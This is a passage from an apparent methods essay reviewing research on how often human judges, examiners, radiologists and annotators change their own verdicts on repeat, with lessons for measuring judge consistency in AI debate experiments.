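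The article's measure of noise is the difference between two professionals' answers divided by their average. Collins explains the method with the example of one person who recommends a price of $200 and another who recommends $400. The difference is $200 and the average is $300, so the noise is about 66%. Averaging over every possible pair gives the score for that decision, which is the relative difference to expect between two professionals picked at random.

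The method became famous for a result about underwriters, the employees who assess a risk and set the premium for insuring it. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'*, an article about the 2021 book, executives expected the underwriters' prices to differ by roughly 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. The article gives the example of one underwriter asking $9,500 and another $16,700. These prices differ by $7,200, which is 55% of their $13,100 average, so the pair is typical, although the article presents it as more extreme. At the 10% difference executives expected, the second price would have been about $10,500.

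If premiums follow a bell curve, a typical gap of 55% corresponds to a standard deviation of between half and three fifths of the average premium. System noise in the federal survey was a similar fraction of the average sentence. The comparison is rough, because the two studies measured noise differently and their cases weren't chosen to be equally difficult. Still, the insurers had a financial reason to be consistent. Kahneman argues that both premiums in the pair are probably mistakes, because the insurer loses money on the policy at $9,500 and loses the customer at $16,700.

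The executives' guess was wrong by a factor of five, perhaps because one underwriter normally handles each application and nobody sees the price a colleague would have quoted. Someone who runs an AI debate experiment with one judge per transcript also never sees a second verdict, and so has no reason to trust an intuition that the judges would mostly agree.

### What a single verdict per case leaves mixed

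Both sentencing teams knew that a judge might disagree with himself. Partridge and Eldridge excluded this inconsistency, such as that caused by a judge's mood, from their definition of disparity. Clancy and colleagues illustrated it with invented sentences from three judges at three different times, but also set it aside, and concluded that their figures probably understated the full extent of disparity.

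The 34% interaction share already includes occasion noise. If a judge was irritable when he read the ninth card, the sentence recorded in the data reflected his irritation. The survey can't show how much of the 34% is occasion noise and how much is stable pattern noise, because each judge sentenced each offender only once. Any audit that collects one quote per underwriter for each application has the same limitation.

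The balanced design of the 16 cards does let us put an upper limit on one kind of occasion noise, random fluctuation in a judge's sentences from card to card. Such fluctuation would spread evenly over the 15 independent comparisons among his sentences, such as robbery against fraud, or a long record against none. Judges' differing reactions to a guilty plea accounted for only 1.0% of the total variance in prison terms, so random fluctuation can have added no more than about 1% to each comparison, or 15% altogether. At least 19 of the 34 points must come from reactions that held across several cards.

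But these reactions only had to last for an interview, which took 90 minutes on average. A judge who had dealt with a vicious robbery that morning might have been harsh on all eight robbers and back to normal the following week. A judge in a bad mood throughout would have raised all 16 sentences, and his mood would have counted as level noise. Some evidence suggests that a good part of the level noise was more durable. Among 116 judges, about 40% of the variation in average prison terms was associated with factors such as region, political outlook and views on the aims of punishment, which don't usually change from one day to the next. But the judges stated their views in the same interview as they passed the sentences, so a mood could have affected both. Separating lasting differences from temporary ones would have required giving the judges the same cases again on a different day, as researchers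 have since done with fingerprint examiners.

### Israeli parole boards before and after a meal

In a real court, a judge can't hear the same case twice as if for the first time. Researchers can instead check whether verdicts vary with something that should be irrelevant, such as the time of day.

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings, mostly on requests for parole, that eight judges on Israeli parole boards made over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of each session, but the rate fell to nearly zero by the end. All eight judges were more favourable at the beginning of a session than at the end. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making one decision after another tired the judges, who then made the easier choice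 of leaving the prisoner where he was. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and favourable rulings 7.4, which fits the idea that refusing is less work.

If the explanation is right, this occasion noise is alarmingly large, since the same prisoner's chances could depend on his place in the queue. But the study compares different prisoners, so the inference works only if those who appear late resemble those who appear early. Danziger and colleagues gave reasons to think they do. The judge decided when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case, and the order depended mainly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived. The prisoners at the end of a session were also similar to the others in the gravity of their crimes, previous time in prison and months served.

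Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, doubted that the order of cases was accidental. They re-examined the data, added 227 decisions from 12 more hearing days, and interviewed lawyers and a judge on one of the panels. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, summarises their findings. Within each session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last and were less likely to win parole. The boards also tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation, though they did not report whether it was as steep.

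Glöckner had a different objection, which applies even if the prisoners arrive in random order. He simulated a judge who makes no errors and never tires, but who has a rough time limit for each session and puts off any case that would overrun it. Favourable rulings take longer, so these are the ones she tends to postpone. With five minutes left, only 12% of the cases that would end favourably still fit, against 46% of those that would end in refusal. Overall, 36% of requests succeed. Among the cases that the judge would start at that point, the share is

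(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

The postponed case opens the next session and raises the share of favourable rulings there above 36%. Glöckner's simulated sessions reproduced both the steep fall in that share and its recovery after a break, even though the simulated judge had no occasion noise.

The simulation shows only that an artefact could have produced the pattern. It assumes that judges can guess, better than chance, how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues report that the judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared. Glöckner thought that superficial signs, such as the thickness of the file, might be enough. When he removed the foresight, most of the effect disappeared. A drop of about 15% remained because he had followed Danziger and colleagues in discarding the last 5% of the data in each session and had let each ruling depend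 slightly on the one before.

He also doubted the size of the effect for a general reason. A fall from 65% to 5% is roughly twice the conventional threshold for a large effect in psychology. But when 23 laboratories jointly tested 2,142 participants to see whether mental effort depletes self-control, the average effect was close to zero.

Two of the original researchers returned to the question with new data in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied decisions that Israeli parole judges made between 2005 and 2008 and found a "similar, though weaker" decline as judges got further from their last break. The decline persisted when the comparison included only prisoners with lawyers, or only those without. The paper also tested several predictions of Glöckner's account and found little sign that judges aiming for a certain session length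 were the main cause. It is a discussion paper that mainly uses the decline as a natural experiment on reoffending, which works only if the decline is real and unrelated to the kind of prisoner. No team without a stake in the result has yet confirmed the decline.

It is therefore doubtful that judges' leniency nearly vanishes before lunch, though a smaller decline is plausible. Fatigue, hunger or some unrecorded feature of the queue could cause such a decline. Studies that don't depend on the queue also support occasion noise in court. Meier and colleagues cite research by Eren and Mocan and by Heyes and Saberian reporting that judges rule more harshly after their college football team loses or when the temperature is high.

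These studies detect only the part of occasion noise that follows something the researchers recorded. A judge whose mood varied for reasons other than meals, football or weather would look steady in all of them. Their averages also can't be turned into a flip rate, because nobody knows what each judge would have decided about the same prisoner at a different hour. People who test debate judges have an easier task in one respect, because they choose the order in which each judge sees the transcripts. If they show the original transcripts early in a session and the reworded ones late, they run into the same problem as the parole researchers, but they can avoid it by shuffling the order for each judge.

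## Fingerprint examiners given the same prints twice

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, collected repeat verdicts from professional fingerprint examiners. They use "repeatability" for an examiner's agreement with his or her own earlier verdicts and "reproducibility" for agreement between examiners. The team worked for the FBI Laboratory and Noblis, a company that does research for it.

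An examiner compares a latent print, the mark a finger leaves by accident at a crime scene, with an exemplar, a cleaner print taken from a known person. He first looks at the latent alone and decides whether it is good enough to identify someone, good enough only to rule someone out, or of no value. If it is usable, he sees the exemplar and gives one of three verdicts: identification (the same finger left both prints), exclusion (different fingers left them), or inconclusive (he can't tell). No numerical standard fixes how much matching detail is enough.

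### The same pairs after seven months

In the first test, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints. About seven months later, 72 of them each judged 25 of their earlier pairs again, without knowing they had seen them before. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. They had chosen difficult pairs, taking the non-matching ones from searches of an FBI database of 580 million fingers.

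Each examiner's 25 pairs included some that the researchers chose because he had got them wrong the first time, so a single repeat rate for all 25 would mean little. The figures below cover only the pairs that the researchers picked at random from the rest.

| True source | First verdict | Number | Same verdict on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different fingers | Exclusion | 470 | 90.6% |
| Different fingers | No conclusion | 175 | 73.1% |
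| Same finger | Identification | 265 | 89.1% |
| Same finger | No conclusion | 527 | 90.9% |

"No conclusion" covers inconclusive verdicts, latents the examiner judged of no value, and a few identifications from latents the examiner had rated good only for exclusion.

Most changes were to or from "no conclusion". On pairs from different fingers, 44 exclusions became "no conclusion" and 47 verdicts went the other way, so 14% of verdicts changed. Comparing only the total number of exclusions, which rose from 470 to 473, would have hidden this inconsistency because the changes nearly cancelled out.

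Outright reversals were rare. None of the exclusions in the table became an identification, and nine of the 265 identifications became exclusions. A debate judge who must choose between two sides has no middle verdict, so the same inconsistency could lead the judge to change sides.

Examiners also rated how difficult each comparison was, and their ratings predicted which verdicts would change. The last two columns give the share of verdicts that the same examiner repeated and the share that another examiner matched.

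| Verdict | Rated difficulty | Repeated by the same examiner | Matched by another examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Obvious to medium | 92% | 85% |
| Identification | Difficult or very difficult | 69% | 55% |
| Exclusion | Obvious to medium | 88% | 77% |
| Exclusion | Difficult or very difficult | 70% | 50% |

On the retest, examiners changed about 8% of their easier identifications and 31% of their difficult ones. Ulery and colleagues advise laboratories not to limit their checks to the difficult cases. The changes also clustered on particular prints. Examiners had initially agreed unanimously about whether each of 107 latent prints was good enough for an identification, and on the retest, only three of those prints had any examiner change that decision.

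Ulery and colleagues explain this by noting that the evidence in a print varies continuously, while examiners must choose among a few verdicts. If a print contains almost exactly as much detail as an examiner requires, a small change in what he notices is enough to change his verdict. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) later attributed variation among examiners to differences in their unstated thresholds.

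### Which errors came back

In the first test, five examiners made six false identifications. Other examiners reached 143 verdicts on the same six pairs, none of them an identification, so the prints did not mislead examiners generally. The examiners who made the errors saw four of the six pairs again, and they excluded two and judged two inconclusive. These errors look like passing lapses, but four retests are very few. Even if each error had a 50% chance of being repeated, there would be a one in 16 chance of seeing no repeats.

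False exclusions were far more common. In the first test, the 72 examiners made them in 8.8% of their comparisons of same-finger pairs. When the researchers retested 226 of these errors, the examiners repeated 68 (30%). They changed 97 to inconclusive and 47 to the correct identification, and in the other 14 cases they decided that the latent print had no value.

Including latents of no value, false exclusions made up about 6% of all verdicts on same-finger pairs. If every examiner had been equally likely to make this error on every pair, about 6% of the false exclusions would have been repeated on retest. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would make the same mistake on the same pair 19% of the time, so the error is more likely on some pairs than on others. The original examiner repeated it 30% of the time. Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the gap between 19% and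 30% to some examiners being too ready to exclude in general, which is a form of level noise.

The first round was enough to estimate the 6% and the 19%, because many examiners had judged each pair. The retest was needed to find that examiners didn't repeat 70% of the errors seven months later.

Even two rounds can't fully separate stable errors from occasional ones. The 68 of 226 errors that examiners repeated may have been fixed convictions and the rest lapses, or every one of these examiners may have had a 30% chance of going wrong on his pair each time he saw it. A third round would distinguish the two cases, since all 68 repeated errors would recur in the first and only about 20 in the second.

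Ulery and colleagues estimate that if examiners rechecked all their own exclusions months later, the rate of undetected false exclusions would fall from 8.8% to 2.7%. A check by a colleague who didn't know the first verdict would bring it down to 1.7%, because the colleague is less likely to share the first examiner's readiness to exclude. Rechecking can also introduce errors. On the same-finger pairs in the first table, where nobody had made a false exclusion the first time, examiners made 24 in 792 retests.

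### Disagreement with oneself and with colleagues

On pairs from different fingers, examiners disagreed with their own earlier verdicts about 70% as often as they disagreed with each other. By the formula for the rate of disagreement between two judges, roughly 70% of the disagreement between examiners was occasion noise, and 30% came from consistent differences between them. The split was similar when examiners judged whether a latent was good enough for an identification. On the 197 latents that had divided them, examiners changed their own answers 17% of the time, and two examiners differed 25% of the time.

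Lasting differences between examiners were larger on same-finger pairs, because some examiners made many more false exclusions than others. Similarly, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, found that a limited number of the 173 examiners who compared bullets and cartridge cases made most of the errors. But an examiner with a high error rate might still err on different bullets each time.

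Some latents had appeared twice within the first test, typically a week apart, so Ulery and colleagues could also compare a short interval with a long one. Examiners changed their minds about whether a latent was good enough for an identification 7.8% of the time within the first test and 10.3% of the time after seven months, so about three quarters of the inconsistency was already present after about a week. Some examiners may have remembered a latent from a week earlier, in which case the 7.8% would be too low and the longer interval would have made even less difference.

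These rates apply to hard pairs and to examiners who knew they were taking a test. The 72 who came back had a higher false exclusion rate in the first test than the rest, 8.8% against 6.4%. In casework, examiners usually have hours or days to reconsider before they report, so Ulery and colleagues think their study may underestimate how consistent working examiners are.

### Doctors who reread the same images

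It is hard to say how typical the fingerprint examiners are. Ashton (2000) reviewed experiments in which professionals judged the same material twice in conditions resembling their work. Most of the research came from medicine and psychology, weather forecasting, personnel management and business. Average reliability differed between fields, and between repeats within one session and repeats a few days to several months later. The studies varied so much in design and quality that Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

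A later comparison comes from medicine, where a verdict can be as simple as a debate judge's. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed two experiments in which practitioners gave yes/no verdicts on the same images twice. In the first, 102 radiologists decided whether to recall women for further tests after a mammogram, then judged many of the same mammograms 3 to 9 months later. The median radiologist changed 21% of verdicts, and the middle half changed between 14% and 28%. In the second, 13 radiologists and chiropractors read 300 X-rays of the lower spine twice, three months apart. The median reader changed 13% of verdicts, and the middle half changed between 9% and 15%.

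All the repeated mammograms came from women without cancer, so every mistake was an unnecessary recall. The median radiologist was right on 72% of them the first time and 68% the second, so wrong verdicts rose from 28% to 32%. Since 21% of verdicts changed, about 12.5% went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. That leaves 19.5% wrong both times, or about 70% of the original errors. This estimate is rough because it treats medians as averages, but it is far higher than the 30% of false exclusions that the fingerprint examiners repeated. A second reading by the same radiologist would have missed most of these unnecessary recalls.

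A changed verdict isn't always noise. The spine readers' median accuracy rose from 86% to 91% between rounds, so some of their changes were improvements. Something about the readers or their circumstances had shifted, and the flip rate alone isn't enough to separate that shift from random variation.

Litvinova and colleagues used a simple model to explain why experts change their answers more often on hard cases. In the model, an expert samples a fixed, odd number of cues from an image and follows the majority. Suppose a radiologist samples five cues. If 80% of the cues in the mammogram point to the right answer, she will be right 94% of the time and will change her answer on 11% of repeats. If 60% do, she will be right 68% of the time and will change her answer on 43% of repeats. If 20% do, she will again change her answer on 11% of repeats, but she will be wrong 94% of the time.

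The readings broadly matched the model. The more the experts had split over an image the first time, the more likely each was to reverse their own verdict months later, and this held for mammograms that most radiologists had misread. The evidence on such images was weaker for the spine X-rays, because few were misread by most readers. Experts also changed their verdicts more often when they had been less confident. Before adjusting for how far the experts had split, inconsistency varied much more between images than between experts.

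The model assumes that all experts are alike, so two of them would disagree exactly as often as one disagrees with himself. But the fingerprint examiners disagreed with colleagues more often than with themselves. The link between difficulty and flips doesn't depend on the assumption that experts are alike, so it is still useful to anyone who can run only one round. Split verdicts, low confidence and high difficulty ratings all indicate which cases are likely to flip on a repeat, though they don't give the flip rate.

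### Why a correlation is not a flip rate

Researchers often report consistency as a correlation between two rounds, which is 1 when the second set of answers rises and falls exactly in step with the first. Correlations can make judges look more consistent than they are. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen asked seven software professionals to estimate how many hours 60 programming tasks would take. Six of the tasks appeared twice, unannounced, at least a month apart. The two rounds had a correlation of 0.7, but the higher estimate of a task was on average 71% above the same person's lower one. One professional estimated 80 hours for a task and later 30.

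The correlation was high because the tasks ranged from about an hour to several days, so even careless estimates separated the long tasks from the short ones. A correlation is also unaffected by any change that applies equally to all the answers. If each second estimate were exactly double the first, the correlation would be 1.

For yes/no verdicts, the correlation depends on how often the judge says yes. If that share, m, is the same in both rounds, the correlation r equals Cohen's kappa, and

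flip rate = 2m(1 − m)(1 − r)

When yes/no verdicts from two rounds have a correlation of 0.7, a judge who says yes half the time flips on 15% of repeats, and one who says yes nine times in ten flips on 5%. The flip rate also depends on whether the researchers correlated verdicts or scores. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.7 between rounds. If we turn them into yes/no verdicts by cutting at the average, 25% of the verdicts will flip.

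The opposite problem appears in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, where pathologists examined 15 tumour samples on two days and estimated the share of cancer cells that carry a particular protein. With a threshold of 1%, 4.1% of the verdicts changed between the two days and kappa was 0.87. With a threshold of 50%, 8.6% changed, but kappa fell only to 0.83. About four fifths of the samples passed the lower threshold and slightly under half passed the higher one, so much more agreement was expected by chance at the lower threshold, and kappa corrects for this.

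A tester who wants to know how often an unchanged transcript will produce a different winner needs the flip rate. The tester can't calculate it from a published correlation without also knowing the judges' average.

### Newer studies and the dispute over inconclusive verdicts

In 2016 PCAST, a council of scientific advisers to the American president, said that forensic methods must be shown to be accurate, repeatable and reproducible. According to *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, PCAST recommended testing examiners on items whose true source the researchers know. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) describes a recent study of this kind, which gave 156 fingerprint examiners 100 pairs of prints each to measure accuracy and reproducibility.

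Researchers disagree about whether firearms examiners are consistent. Investigators in the Ames II study reported that examiners agreed well with their own earlier conclusions and with each other's. *A call for open science in forensics* describes both kinds of agreement as "rather weak" and objects that outside researchers can't freely examine the raw data. The dispute will be hard to settle until they can.

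Much of the argument about forensic accuracy concerns inconclusive verdicts. The retest of same-finger pairs in the first table shows what is at stake. Examiners gave 24 false exclusions, 269 identifications and 499 verdicts of no conclusion. If we divide the errors by all 792 verdicts, the error rate is 3%. If we divide them only by the definite answers, it is 8%. If every "no conclusion" counts as a failure, it is 66%. (None of these is the examiners' real error rate, since the set leaves out pairs that they had wrongly excluded before.)

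In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), about a study of handwriting examiners, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues defend counting an inconclusive verdict as neither an error nor a correct answer. Kukucka had objected that this amounts to counting it as correct. His objection has some support, because keeping inconclusive verdicts in the denominator lowers the error rate just as correct answers would. Hicklin and colleagues reply that they also reported the rate he prefers.

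*How to make better forensic decisions* calls the logic of the inconclusive option flawed because it lets examiners avoid deciding exactly the cases where noise makes a correct answer hard to reach. A low error rate may therefore describe only the cases that were clear enough to decide. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* describes some calculations that treat all inconclusive verdicts as correct, since they reflect real uncertainty, and others that treat them all as failures to reach a decision.

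Neither rule suits every case, because the evidence is sometimes too poor for any verdict but "inconclusive". *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* gives the example of a laboratory that bought two sets of the same firearms test. The bullets in one set were marked clearly enough for a definite answer, but those in the other were not, so "inconclusive" was the best response to them. It is unclear who should decide which response is right. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, suggest asking two questions: whether the examiner followed the method, and how well the method tells matching items from non-matching ones. An examiner who correctly follows a method that rarely reaches a conclusion would do well on the first and badly on the second.

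Flip rates also depend on what counts as a flip. On pairs from different fingers, 14% of verdicts flipped if "no conclusion" counts as its own verdict, and none did if only switches between exclusion and identification count. On same-finger pairs, the rates were 10% and 1%. Testers who let debate judges abstain likewise need to decide, before collecting any verdicts, whether a move from side A to an abstention is a flip.

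## Annotators who label the same text twice

Of the tasks for which researchers have collected repeat verdicts, text annotation is the closest to judging a debate. An annotator reads a text and picks a label from a short list, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". A debate judge does much the same with a longer text and two possible labels. Both work only from words, whereas a fingerprint examiner compares marks that a particular finger either did or didn't leave.

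Researchers in natural language processing use these labels to train and test their systems, but they seldom ask anyone to label the same text twice. In September 2022 Abercrombie and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, which then held more than 80,000 papers. Only 56 reported how often annotators agreed with their own earlier labels. Many of the others had no need to report this, but 56 is still very few. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation. Fifteen didn't make clear how long annotators had waited between rounds, and most of the rest collected the repeat labels in a single session. The papers that gave a reason for collecting repeats usually mentioned quality control, and none discussed the possibility that a changed label might be informative.

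### Four tasks, two weeks apart

Abercrombie and colleagues then collected their own repeat labels for 50 texts from each of four published datasets, choosing texts that had divided the original annotators. In the two social tasks, annotators decided whether a post was offensive and whether a text was positive, negative or objective. In the two linguistic tasks, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither (entailment), and whether an expression such as "it" referred to anything (anaphora). The two rounds were two weeks apart, and 16 of the 30 online workers in the United States who began the study completed both rounds of all four tasks.

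| Task | Same annotator gave the same label again | Two annotators gave the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% |

On average, annotators changed about one label in four when they labeled the same text again. The most consistent annotator repeated 81.5% of labels and the least consistent 67.5%, so a few careless people can't account for the changes.

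Annotators disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with their own earlier labels 25.8% of the time. By the formula for disagreement between two judges, which also holds for three labels, roughly three quarters of the disagreement between people was occasion noise. For fingerprint examiners judging pairs from different fingers, the share was about 70%. The kappa for repeated labels, which Abercrombie and colleagues report as an average over texts, supports the three-quarters estimate. Within a single text, kappa measures the share of variation in labels due to lasting differences between annotators. The average was 0.23, which leaves about three quarters for occasion noise.

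They had expected annotators to hold steadier personal views on the social tasks than on the linguistic ones, but the data didn't support this. By the same calculation, lasting differences between people accounted for about a third of the disagreement on entailment, which researchers usually regard as objective, and less than a fifth on each of the other tasks.

The experiment was small, and its texts were chosen to be contentious, so flip rates on ordinary text might be lower, though the next study suggests not necessarily by much.

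### Hate speech in two languages

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) used 96 reader comments on Fox News articles, which they had not selected for disagreement. Native German speakers who were fluent in English labelled each comment as hateful or not, then repeated the task two to eight weeks later. The analysis covers the 22 annotators who correctly labelled every check item (a comment with an obvious answer) in both rounds.

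Annotators who labeled the same comments twice gave the same label 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. Two different annotators agreed 64.2% of the time. Individuals varied widely. The most consistent annotator repeated 91.6% of labels and the least consistent only 20.0%. Someone who tossed a coin in both rounds would match about half the time, so the least consistent annotator must have reversed labels systematically, despite getting every check item right. The majority label was more stable than the average annotator's labels, staying the same on 88.4% of the comments, but the panel of 22 still reversed itself on about one comment in nine.

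In the study's second round, half of the comments appeared in the same language as before and half in a careful translation. Annotators changed 23.1% of labels when the language changed and 27.7% when it didn't. This is surprising because other research suggests that people find swear words weaker in a second language, which should have led to more changed labels for the translated comments.

Annotators changed 23.1% of their labels on the translated repeats, which was less than on the plain repeats, giving an excess of −4.6 points. Without the plain repeats, a tester could have mistaken the 23.1% for a strong reaction to translation. If the two verdicts are independent, a change of wording can only raise the flip rate or leave it unchanged, for the same people and the same comments, averaged over both languages. The negative excess must then come from chance or from which comments and annotators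 landed in which condition. Abercrombie and colleagues suspect that 96 comments were too few to isolate an effect of language.

### How long to wait

In their hate-speech paper, Abercrombie and colleagues argue that repeats within one session make annotators look too consistent, because someone who labelled a text 20 minutes ago may remember the answer or lean towards it without remembering. The argument is plausible, but the study has no same-session group to test it. The best support comes from two earlier papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found in their review. Li and colleagues (2010) asked annotators to match words in a text with words in its translation, then to repeat the task after one week, two weeks or a month. Consistency fell steadily as the interval grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared ratings repeated after a few minutes with ratings repeated after up to a few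 days, and inconsistency again grew with the interval. In the hate-speech study, agreement didn't fall further after the first two weeks, though few annotators returned late enough to show a trend.

Such a decline may come from fading memory or from drift in the annotator's judgement over time. If memory is the cause, the short interval gives a flip rate that is too low. If drift is the cause, the short interval correctly measures the noise on a given day, and the longer one also includes the change in the annotator's judgement.

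Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, asked annotators to rate texts again after four months. In interviews, two annotators said they recognised some of the texts, such as a news story about a house fire, but neither remembered the scores they had given. This suggests that annotators can recognise a text without remembering their verdict, although the earlier answer may still influence them.

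### Three students and a minute's gap

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of time. Three students who were native speakers of Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, each labelled about 3,500 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The software recorded the time of every label. The study measures agreement between people, since nobody labelled the corpus twice, and the interval is the time between the first and the last student's label on the same tweet.

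| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues call this interval the strongest predictor of agreement. They suggest that students who label a tweet together have similar energy levels and read borderline cases similarly. They recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label the same tweets together live online.

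The effect of the interval between labels is hard to separate from other changes during the project. The students worked through seven batches in order, and kappa fell from 0.92 in the first to 0.60 in the last. A student's two labels for a tweet were on average less than a day apart in the first two batches, but over 20 days apart in the seventh. By then two of the students were also giving long runs of the same label, which suggests that they had stopped thinking about each tweet, and the later batches overlapped with tests and the end of the semester. Comparing tweets with short and long intervals therefore largely compares early, careful work with late, tired work. Making the comparison within a single batch would help to separate the effect of the interval from these other changes.

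The paper says that the students worked independently and couldn't see one another's labels, but the top row of the table also raises doubt about their independence. For 901 tweets, a quarter of the corpus, all three labels arrived within a minute of each other. The typical student spent around 20 seconds per tweet at the start of the project and under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. To finish so close together so often, the students must have been moving through the same list in the same order at nearly the same time, perhaps in the same room. They could have talked to each other even though the software hid their labels.

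The paper doesn't show that the students conferred, but its figures fit that explanation better than they fit shared energy and habits. If shared energy and habits were the cause, students who labelled a tweet ten minutes apart should have agreed more than students who labelled it ten hours apart. Kappa was 0.80 in both groups, and it jumped only when the interval fell below a minute. The comparison is rough because the group with intervals of 1 to 60 minutes has only 120 tweets. If the students did confer, live sessions would raise agreement without making the labels any better. Panels of debate judges also need their members to judge independently.

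### When the second answer is better, or just different

Some annotators label a text differently the second time because they have changed. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar et al., 2026) studied 25 people who labelled AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. They marked which of 20 influence techniques, such as flattery, appeared in each one. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again from scratch.

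The annotators kept about 65% of their technique labels on the second pass. Their agreement with themselves (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.44, compared with about 0.32 between different annotators. The psychologists and communication experts were more consistent (0.51) than the teenagers, parents and teachers (0.39).

If all the changes had been noise, switches from one technique to another would have been about as common as switches back, and the total for each technique would have stayed roughly the same. That happened with the fingerprint examiners' exclusions. Here the overall total barely changed, from 1,821 labels to 1,816, but "liking" fell by a quarter and "labeling" rose by almost half. Markiewicz and colleagues think the annotators had learned to replace a vague, intuitive category with more specific ones. The annotators also worked faster the second time and felt more competent.

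To see whether the later labels were better, the researchers gave an AI model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and measured how well its labels for other dialogues matched the annotators'. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.521 with first-round examples and 0.536 with second-round examples. This small gain could reflect learning or drift. The test labels came from the same annotators during the two weeks between the rounds, so if the group had settled into new habits, second-round examples would match those labels better even if the habits were no improvement. A question-and-answer session after the first round may also have changed how annotators used the categories. With no correct answers to check against, Markiewicz and colleagues say only that the process "may" increase competence. In either case the change has a direction, so in a debate experiment that always showed the original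 transcript before the reworded one, it would look like an effect of the wording.

In the Estonian study, three annotators each rated 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with each annotator's own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42).

The choice of texts probably explains much of this. Gailit and colleagues picked 220 of the 250 because one annotator's first score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Suppose two annotators would both usually rate a text at about 60, but in the first round they give it 95 and 20. Those unusual scores put the text in the second round. When the annotators see it again, both are likely to score it near 60, so they agree with each other but not with their own first scores. Statisticians call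 this regression to the mean, and it happens when researchers select cases for their extreme results. In the first round, the same two annotators' scores for all 1,000 texts correlated at 0.63, so the second round partly just restored their usual level of agreement.

Selection may not fully explain the rise in agreement. The annotators must have really differed on some of the chosen texts, so their correlation on this subset should have been lower than 0.63, but it was higher. A fourth annotator, who was rating the texts for the first time, had correlations of only 0.42 and 0.40 with the pair's second scores. The pair may have begun to score more alike because of their shared experience of the task. A tester who repeats only the transcripts that divided the judges would probably find the judges less consistent with themselves, and more in agreement with each other, than they usually are.

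One of the Estonian annotators also described a source of occasion noise. After several subjective texts in a row, this annotator started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next text lower than usual. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so the same text could follow an opinion piece for one person and a recipe for another.

### Choosing between two AI answers

Companies that build chatbots collect judgments that closely resemble debate verdicts. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and the company trains its model to produce answers that people prefer. Early papers on the method reported agreement between different people. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reported that the labellers who supplied the training data agreed with one another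 about 73% of the time. Labellers in a separate group, who supplied none of the data, agreed about 77% of the time.

These figures mix lasting differences in taste with occasion noise. If occasion noise made up three quarters of the disagreement, as it did in the four-task experiment, InstructGPT labellers would have reversed about a fifth of their own choices if they had labelled the same text again. That is only a guess, because the tasks and the people were different.

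Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had annotators rate some pairs of AI answers twice, though for how similar the answers were and not which was better. Eight annotators rated pairs from 1 (as different as two answers to the question could be) to 5 (nearly identical). They rated overall similarity in one round, and similarity of meaning and of form in another a day later. In each round, every annotator rated three pairs a second time, at least 12 items after the first, with the left and right answers swapped.

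The annotators gave the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. With so few repeats, the true rate of identical ratings for overall similarity could be from about 45% to 85%. The two rounds took each annotator about an hour in total, so some may have remembered their first ratings, which would raise agreement. Even so, these rates of roughly two thirds to four fifths fit the annotation studies.

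Swapping the answers does no harm in this study, because the similarity of two answers doesn't depend on which is on the left. A preference might. Suppose that a judge picks answer X with probability 0.8 when it is on the left and 0.6 when it is on the right. If X stays on the left, the judge flips on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of repeats. If X moves to the right for the second reading, the two verdicts differ with probability

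0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%

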